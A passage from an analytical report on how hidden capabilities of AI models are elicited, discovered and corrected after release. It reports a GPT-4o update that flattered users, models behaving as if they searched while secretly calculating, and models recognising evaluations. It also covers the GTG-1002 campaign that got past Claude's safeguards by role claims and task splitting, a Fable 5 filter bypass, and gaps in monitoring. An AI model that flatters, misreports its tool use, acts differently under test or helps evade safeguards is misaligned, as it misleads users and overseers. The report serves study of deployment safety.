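In one of the paper's examples, a model writes 100 answers to a mathematical word problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge them, picks the best. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion that did not use it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the method improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power would have. Training the judge took only about 0.05% as much computing power as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times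 as much as it did without the method.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. If, hypothetically, developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a fivefold increase would take a little over one year and a 20-fold increase a little over two. At that rate, a tester who overlooked such a technique could underrate a model by about one or two years of compute growth, at least on the tasks where the technique helps.

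The individual figures are less reliable than the general finding. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other papers, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that favored their methods. The gain for chain-of-thought prompting, more than nine on many tests, comes from comparing different sizes of PaLM, a Google model. But Google had trained the largest version too little for its size, which exaggerated the gain, and the researchers got much lower estimates from newer models. A figure can also be high simply because extra training does little for the task. One calculation in the paper gave a gain of 1.2 million on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the researchers call some of those estimates implausibly high.

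These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI trained o3 to reason in steps, so users no longer need to discover that method, and the ninefold gain is unlikely to recur. But the paper's explanation of why gains continue still seems right. Researchers improve and combine old techniques, and some techniques work only once models are large enough.

Like METR, Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. They cite as an example Anthropic's 2023 practice of counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time. That rule is cautious by ordinary standards, but o3's 8 successes in 100 attempts on Heelan's known flaw would still have counted as a failure.

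### Tools that give a model something new to do

In the chess, photograph and Linux cases, the user only had to ask in the right way. Other users and researchers built software around a model so that it could do things it could not do alone. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by April the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub was AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out one after another. AutoGPT's popularity did not prove that it worked well. When Kinniment and colleagues tested four systems of this kind that year, the systems could usually do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

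Boiko and colleagues got further in a narrower field, also in 2023. They connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Given a short request such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", it could look up the chemistry, develop a procedure, and write the code to run the robot. The system synthesised several substances. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a compute-equivalent gain is meaningless here, because no amount of extra training would let a model that only produces text move liquids around a laboratory.

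New software can also make an older model outperform its successor. Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an agent called LATS, which has a model write several attempts at a program, test them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, scored higher on a standard programming test than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. LATS used roughly 80 times as much computing power per problem. Evaluators could not have tested GPT-3.5 with LATS at the model's launch because LATS did not exist yet.

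### Revealed or added

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell whether an ability was already in a model or was added by someone. It informally defines a model as having a capability if the model performs the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. A model that translates French words well when told to imitate a professional translator could already translate, but if it does so only with a French dictionary in the prompt, the dictionary supplied the ability. By this test, the chess prompt revealed an existing ability, while the laboratory robot added a new one.

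The table lists the cases from shortest lag to longest. Where it gives only the year of a demonstration, the lag is approximate or a maximum.

| Capability and model | Release | First public demonstration | Lag | Finder and method | Measured result | Revealed or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | Under a day | Slatton; a bare list of moves | About 1,800 Elo | Revealed |
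| Locating photographs, o3 | 16 April 2025 | By 26 April 2025 | At most 10 days | Willison and others; a one-line prompt | Narrowly beat a master-level player over five rounds | Revealed |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020 | About a month | Users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon; prompts that had the model work in steps | None at the time; later a gain of more than nine on many tests with PaLM | Revealed |
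| Finding an unknown kernel flaw, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 36 days | Heelan; 100 runs on a large body of code | One new flaw | Revealed |
| Finding a known kernel flaw, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | About 3 months | Heelan; 100 runs on selected code | 3 successes in 100 | Revealed |
| Chess, GPT-4o | May 2024 | November 2024 | About 6 months | Dynomight; three examples and a repeated move list | Almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Revealed |
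| Running chemistry experiments, GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2023 | At most 9 months | Boiko and colleagues; web search and a robot | Several substances made | Added |
| Programming with an agent, GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2023 | About a year at most | Zhou and colleagues; the LATS agent | Outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt | Added |

The lags in the first four rows can fairly be called "soon". In the first three, a user needed only a simple prompt and could easily check the answer. Finding the unknown kernel flaw took an expert who was already studying the right piece of code. In most of the cases with longer lags, someone had to invent a technique or build a tool. This fits the earlier point that extra users help little until someone invents a method for bringing out the capability, although GPT-3's users came up with step-by-step prompting within weeks.

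Whether a user revealed or added an ability affects what the developer could have done beforehand, even though it makes no difference to someone harmed by it. Testers could have brought out a revealed ability before release with a better prompt or more attempts, but they can allow for a tool nobody has built only by leaving a margin for error. Discoveries that need only a prompt also spread faster, because a prompt is easy to copy. Another user repeated Slatton's chess result almost at once, while repeating the chemistry experiments takes a laboratory robot and the skill to connect it. Developers therefore have less time to react when someone publishes a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability.

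### The capabilities missing from the record

A table of lags between release and discovery can include only capabilities that somebody has found. The capabilities that take users longest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the average observed lag is shorter than the true average.

Suppose a model has 100 hidden capabilities, and users discover each of them at random with an average wait of three years. After one year, they will have found about 28, with an average lag of just under six months. Someone who looked only at the record of discoveries, which leaves out the other 72, might conclude that users find hidden capabilities in about half a year.

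If the average wait is instead 30 years, users will find only about three capabilities in the first year, but the average lag for those three will again be about six months. Lags observed over a short period are therefore almost useless for estimating the true average. The number of discoveries differs greatly between the two examples, but using it to estimate the average would require knowing how many capabilities there were to find.

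The real record has further gaps. Capabilities that users have not found by the time they move on to a newer model may stay unknown. People also tend to publish findings that are entertaining or good for their reputation, which may be why games feature so prominently, while criminals keep quiet about theirs. Secrecy can also make an individual lag look too long, as with Heelan's finding, because the public learns of the discovery only later. But that error is probably small compared with the effect of leaving out everything that nobody has found. The 2026 article on o3 includes a question about the same problem, "What obscure capabilities did we never find?"

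The record may instead be short because there is little to find, which would be more reassuring. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "only a few natural elicitation failures are known", meaning cases in which a model could do a task but didn't when prompted, even though nobody had set it up to fail. By then, researchers had been trying new prompts on large models for about four years. If prompts often missed large abilities, researchers would probably have noticed more cases.

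This is some evidence that such failures are uncommon, but an elicitation failure becomes known only when a later attempt succeeds, so the remark is subject to the same bias as the table. Their definition also excludes abilities that appear only with tools or fine-tuning, such as those in the chemistry and programming cases.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Because natural examples were scarce, Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without the password. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining errors in code, and a simple artificial task.

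The researchers could recover the ability surprisingly easily when they had good examples. On tasks that required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject could also restore performance in others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

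Poor examples worked less well. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed the weaker one but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples they supplied. They point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model for those tests on answers from an earlier Claude.

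The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. This recovered most of the model's ability in programming and in explaining errors. In mathematics, it did much worse when the model had learned to imitate a very weak model, because there were then too few correct answers to learn from.

The results are encouraging for testing before release, since a developer can fine-tune its own model at any time. But the artificial locks may be easier to undo than natural ones, because the researchers had deliberately trained each model to do the hidden task well, whereas nobody intends a naturally hidden ability. In the artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. The experiments also cover only abilities that some prompt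 could bring out, so they don't show what a model might do with a new tool.

Fine-tuning on human-written examples is least reliable at revealing abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples. A developer could still use reinforcement learning if it could recognise a correct answer, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Where experts can neither produce good answers nor check the model's, a developer could fine-tune the model at length and still not know which abilities it had missed.

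## From a discovery to a correction

A discovery protects nobody until the developer learns of it and acts. How soon the developer learns depends largely on who made the discovery. Many users are eager to publish what they find, but those who mean to misuse a capability keep quiet about it.

### Public posts and private reports

Public posts are the fastest channel. When Slatton wrote about chess and Willison about photographs, OpenAI could read their posts as soon as anyone else could. But the developer has to pick out the important posts from many exaggerated ones. If the capability is dangerous, people who want to misuse it learn of it at the same time as the developer.

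A private report avoids that problem. Software companies have had procedures for handling such reports for decades, and Heelan could wait for a fix to the Linux flaw before he published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI researchers have no comparably safe and reliable way to tell a company about a jailbreak. This is partly because an honest tester who asks a model for dangerous help looks just like someone who wants the help. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so the tester may lose their account.

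Some developers are adding channels for reporting problems with their models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a HackerOne programme through which researchers can report ways of getting past the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These arrangements suit jailbreaks better than hidden capabilities. Someone who found an ability that nobody had thought to guard against would not have broken any safeguard, so the finding might fall outside the programme.

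Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Sharing information is useful because a prompt that brings out an ability in one company's model often works on a competitor's, as happened with step-by-step prompting.

### What monitoring can and cannot catch

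Monitoring is the main way to catch people who hide their discoveries from the developer. Automated filters check requests and answers during a conversation, and other programs search stored conversations for suspicious patterns. Investigators then examine the accounts these systems flag.

The filters work best on misuse that the developer expected, so monitoring is likely to be weakest where under-elicitation has led the developer to underestimate the model most. An investigator might still notice an unexpected kind of attack through its side effects, such as an unusual volume of requests.

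Monitoring is also limited by what records the developer keeps. Some business customers have contracts under which it keeps no record of their conversations. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but if the developer later learns of a new kind of misuse, it cannot check who has already tried it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study and block jailbreaks. Anthropic concedes that this policy had real downsides with customers. But a search of those records would reach back only a month, while some of the capabilities in the public record took users three or six months to find.

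A careful attacker can split a project across several accounts or several companies' models. Each developer then has only part of the evidence, and a request to tidy up code or explain an error message may look ordinary by itself.

### Legal duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

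California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

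Both sets of rules mainly cover reports from the developer to the government, so they begin to apply after the reporting lag has ended. They also largely leave out discoveries that have not yet hurt anyone. If a user shows that a model can plan an intrusion into a power company but does not carry out the plan, there is normally no incident to report.

The rules may still shorten the reporting lag indirectly. SB 53 requires the state to give members of the public a way to report incidents, and the European code mentions user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as possible ways to monitor a released model. A developer that has to report incidents also has a reason to prepare for them. But the deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they do little to speed up reports from a developer that isn't looking for incidents.

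### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting passwords, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

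The attackers got past the safeguards by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and by dividing the operation into small tasks that each seemed harmless. Someone therefore had to connect the requests to recognise the attack.

Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the activity. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the correction time for the accounts involved was roughly ten days. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. The reporting lag is unknown because Anthropic said when it detected the campaign but not when the campaign began. If the group had been active for two weeks before detection, the misuse lasted about 24 days in all, and if it had been active for two months, about 70.

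Ten days is a short time for an investigation but a long time for an automated attack, which can copy a company's files in minutes. The capability was also only partly hidden, since Anthropic had expected Claude's cyber abilities to grow but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

GTG-1002 shows that a developer can catch skilled people who are trying to stay hidden, but not how often this happens. Such investigations have since become routine. A public catalogue of malicious software links Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 to 37 labels like GTG-1002. These cover only the misuse Anthropic found, and nobody knows what share of all misuse that is.

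### Bans, rollbacks, filters and suspensions

A developer that learns of a problem can ban the accounts involved, return to an earlier version of the model, add or change a filter, or suspend the model. All four require a hosted model, since nobody can recall published weights.

Banning an account takes minutes once the developer has identified it and inconveniences almost nobody else. But the model can still do what it could before, so the banned user may return under another name and others may discover the same method. A ban is therefore a poor response when many people can use the capability, although it works well against a single abuser.

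A rollback replaces the model with its previous version. OpenAI's handling of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a very simple case. OpenAI had released the update to ChatGPT's users by 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered people and endorsed plainly bad ideas. Users posted many examples over the following weekend. By OpenAI's account, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

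Users were therefore exposed to the update for about four days. The circumstances favoured a quick correction, since anyone could notice the flattery in an ordinary conversation, people had no reason to keep it secret, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. The main drawback of going back to that version was losing whatever the update had improved.

Even before release, however, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. So part of the failure was that OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers' concerns.

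A rollback works only if the problem came with the new version. When users find a capability months after release, the previous version may have it too, especially if the discovery depends on a new technique. An agent like LATS, which improved GPT-3.5 long after its release, might work on every version still in service. Customers may also have built products around the current model by then, so withdrawing it is more disruptive than undoing a recent change.

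A filter can block one kind of request and leave the rest of the model available. Its main drawback is false alarms, which can greatly outnumber correct blocks when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would block 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

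Some developers accept this drawback when the possible harm is great enough. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with biology filters that it knew would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It later narrowed one of the filters. Starting with a wide filter and narrowing it gradually gives some protection against capabilities that the tests missed, but only in the subjects the filter covers.

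Suspending the model works within hours and requires almost no understanding of the problem, but it takes the model away from everyone, including people who depend on it for useful work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fullest public example of a suspension began with Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given a model called Mythos to a few organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with the new Mythos 5 but had filters intended to block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

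Anthropic says that its own teams, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that opens up a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic also said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters within about two days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least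 five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after its release.

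Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the change.

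Even with 99% of attempts blocked, one in 100 would get through. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who keeps trying gives the developer more chances to notice. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, though, so it is weak evidence about methods nobody has reported.

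On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

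### How serious the bypass was

The government and Anthropic agreed that the filters had failed but disagreed about almost everything else. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. They also said that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said it had never refused to fix anything.

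Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

By 30 June, Anthropic had tested this more thoroughly. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

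Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders would ask. Anthropic had chosen its reviewer by giving her the report, but she specializes in how researchers disclose security flaws.

The government has published much less. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed there had been no review by other agencies. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. Anthropic says the center's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

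On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about uplift. It named other models that could do the same work, and researchers could check that claim once they had the report. Officials have not shown that the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work is harder to accept in full. Its guide to Fable 5's filters lists writing exploits among the activities they should block, even though many security professionals do it legitimately. The filter therefore failed at something it was meant to do, although the failure probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

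The case is evidence much more about correction than about discovery. Anthropic already knew what the underlying model could do and had built the filters because of it. The people who found the bypass were professional researchers at a company with its own security staff, so their speed is little evidence of how soon ordinary users would find an ability that the developer had missed.

This case is mixed evidence that a developer can correct a problem found after release. Anthropic could remove the model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, and the new filter seems to stop the reported technique. But Anthropic acted under a legal order that it thought was mistaken, and the suspension also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their systems. The dispute over severity might have lasted longer if the finding had concerned a hidden capability, because the developer's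 own tests would have suggested that the model could not do what the finder claimed.

Heavy penalties could also make the next correction harder. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts fear companies will remove abilities that defenders rely on. Some people who find a minor jailbreak may hesitate to report it if they think they could lose a model they use every day, but companies that sell competing models might have an incentive to exaggerate minor findings.

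### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's version, published after Fable 5 returned, rates a cyber jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
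| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores together give a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is assigned level 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

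Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero because any scanner can detect the flaw.

Amazon's technique would also score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's account of the facts, and high on the government's. A shared scale would not have ended that argument by itself, but it would have directed attention to whether other available models could do the same work, which experiments can test.

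The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a similar scale for use across the industry, with four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scale as unfinished, with comments open until 21 December, and reports that the Forum advises against relying on it yet. The highest score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as the same model without safeguards. This comparison is useful only if the developer knows how capable the model is without safeguards. If testers have underestimated the model, they may also underrate a jailbreak that exposes some of its hidden abilities.

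### Replaying real conversations before the next release

Iterative deployment should also improve the tests for the next model. The simplest way is to add a test for whatever went wrong, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy after the GPT-4o rollback. This prevents the same problem from recurring but does not help with new ones.

OpenAI's deployment simulation is more ambitious because it uses ordinary conversations, not just known failures. Williams and colleagues take people's conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model labels each reply for known kinds. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is public, the researchers check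 the forecast by making the same measurements on its real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying to the user about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They tested earlier models retrospectively.

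When a type of forbidden content became at least one and a half times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The figure for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was 54%, little better than chance. The older tests did not measure other kinds of misbehaviour, so they could not be compared on those. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

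Its forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each problem would remain as common as it had been with the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Where rates had changed substantially, the simulation's forecast was the more accurate one in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings, and they think they can reduce those differences. They found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model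 in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

The simulation is also harder for a model to recognise as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Replaying real use may therefore make models less likely to behave differently under test, provided they have no other clue that they are being tested.

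The main study's choice of conversations seriously limits what it can show about hidden capabilities. It used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding tool, and all use through the programming interface for outside developers. Heelan found the Linux flaw through the programming interface, and GTG-1002 worked through a coding tool, so the sample would not have included similar activity.

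Simulating such work is harder because a model's next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding tool, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real version chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the method may eventually cover some of the settings where skilled users make discoveries.

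Replayed conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. Users who believe that a model cannot break into a network will rarely ask it to, so the records will contain few serious attempts for the new model to continue. The method also does not look for dangerous abilities directly, because its 20 categories describe misbehaviour. Solving an unusually difficult technical problem would not by itself fall into any of them.

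## When late discovery is affordable

A developer can often correct a problem after release, but by then people may have misused the capability for some time. If the hidden capability is playing chess unexpectedly well, the delay does no harm. If it helps people commit fraud, the harm grows every day, and if it could cause a disaster, a single day might be too long. A simple calculation shows roughly how these cases differ and how much extra testing is worth doing.

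### The expected cost of a missed capability

Some harm, such as that from fraud and spam, accumulates steadily while a capability is available. If the harm is h dollars a day and the exposure window lasts T days, the total cost is hT dollars.

Other harm comes from a single irreversible event. Let V be the loss from that event and μ the chance that it happens on a given day if it hasn't happened already. The chance that T days pass without it is about e^(−μT), so the expected loss over those days is about (1 − e^(−μT))V.

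Neither cost arises unless testing missed the capability. If the chance of a miss is q, the expected costs before release are:

- qhT for steady harm
- q(1 − e^(−μT))V for a single irreversible loss

Suppose q is 5% and T is 60 days. Steady harm of $1 million a day then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 60 × $1 million, or $3 million. Suppose also that the irreversible event would cause a loss of $1 trillion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each day. The chance of it happening within 60 days is about 0.06%, and multiplying that by q and the loss gives an expected cost of about $30 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

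Now suppose the developer could halve q by spending another $5 million on elicitation.

| | Steady harm | Single irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost when q is 5% | $3 million | $30 million |
| Expected cost when q is 2.5% | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Saving from extra elicitation | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Net result after paying $5 million | Loss of $3.5 million | Gain of $10 million |

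The argument from users is right for the steady harm. The developer is better off releasing the model, waiting for someone to find the capability and then correcting it. Extra elicitation would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded about $3.3 million a day or the window lasted more than 200 days.

For the irreversible loss, the extra elicitation is worth doing even though the chance of disaster, taking q into account, is only about one in 33,000.

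### Which inputs matter most

When μT is small, both formulas are close to simple products, so doubling any input roughly doubles the expected cost. The most important inputs are therefore the ones a developer knows least about. The next table changes one input at a time in the irreversible-loss example, which has an expected cost of $30 million.

| Input | Low value | Expected cost | High value | Expected cost |
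|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss, q | 1% | $6 million | 20% | $120 million |
| Exposure window, T | 4 days | $2 million | 180 days | $90 million |
| Size of the loss, V | $10 billion | $0.3 million | $10 trillion | $300 million |
| Daily hazard, μ | 1 in 10 million | $0.3 million | 1 in 10,000 | $300 million |

The low value for the window comes from GPT-4o's flattering update, and the high one from the late discovery that GPT-4o could play chess well. The other ranges are guesses, but it seems fair to make those for the loss and the hazard much wider. A developer can learn something about q from how often later elicitation beats its own tests, and about T from past incidents, but it has no comparable record of catastrophes for estimating the loss and the hazard.

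The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Roughly 1,400 days have passed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, without an AI-caused loss of $1 trillion. Even if the hazard had been constant throughout, the rule of three would only show that it was below about 2 in 1,000 a day, a limit around 200 times the hazard in the example. Today's models can also do much more than those of 2022, so the early years provide little evidence about the present risk.

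Moderate improvements in speed also help less when the hazard is high. At 1% a day, the chance of the event is 45% over 60 days and 26% over 30. The developer would have to shorten the window to five days to reduce the chance to 5%. If the window never closes, as with published weights, any constant hazard eventually makes the loss almost certain.

The benefit of extra testing is also uncertain. The example assumes that spending $5 million on it halves q, but testers can find only the capabilities that existing methods reveal. If nine-tenths of the $30 million expected loss came from capabilities that need a technique nobody has invented yet, perfect testing with today's methods would save at most $3 million.

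Testing may also delay the release. If ten more days of testing delayed a model worth $2 million a day to its users, the total cost would be $25 million, more than the $15 million saved. So the developer needs to know whether it can test while it prepares the release anyway, or whether testing would make the public wait longer.

### Who finds the capability first

The calculation so far includes steady harm from the day of release, but nobody can deliberately misuse a capability before finding it. The harm from deliberate misuse depends heavily on whether the first person to find the capability will misuse it or report it.

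Suppose misusers, taken together, find the capability at a rate of a per day, and people who would report it find it at a rate of b. If both rates are constant and the searches are independent, the chance that nobody has found it by day t is e^(−(a + b)t). Multiplying this by a, and adding up over all days, gives the chance that a misuser is first:

a/(a + b).

The average wait for the first discovery is 1/(a + b) days. If misusers alone would take 300 days on average to find a capability and reporters alone would take 100, a misuser finds it first 25% of the time, and the first discovery comes after 75 days on average.

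If the mix of people stayed the same, doubling the number of users would double the rates at which honest users and misusers discover a capability. The first discovery would then come in half the time, but a misuser would still make it in 25% of cases, which limits the argument for relying on users.

A reward that doubled the reporters' rate of discovery would reduce the misusers' chance of finding a capability first to 14%. Refusals could have the opposite effect. If half the reporters stopped at the first refusal but the misusers kept trying, the misusers' chance would rise to 40%.

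Even when a reporter finds the capability first, misusers may still find it before the developer blocks it. If the developer needs 15 days to hear of the discovery and block the capability, misusers have about a 5% chance of finding it independently in that time, which raises the overall chance of misuse from 25% to 29%. A public post about the discovery could raise that chance much further by giving everyone the method.

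When a misuser finds the capability first and nobody notices the misuse, it continues until an honest person finds the same capability, which takes another 100 days on average, and then for the 15 days needed for reporting and correction. So about a quarter of cases bring 115 days of misuse, and the rest bring almost none. The average duration of misuse is about 29 days, although the average exposure window is 115. If harm accumulates steadily, the expected harm from late discovery is therefore considerably lower than hT. For a catastrophe that needs only one successful use, the 29% chance of misuse matters much more than its average length.

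Constant rates are a simplification, because bug hunters find most flaws early and a new technique can suddenly make discovery easy for everyone. Helpful reporters and criminals may also search different places, as appeared to happen with the exploited Firefox flaws. A developer could therefore have many helpful reporters but a very low b for the capability that criminals want most.

### The value of keeping a choice open

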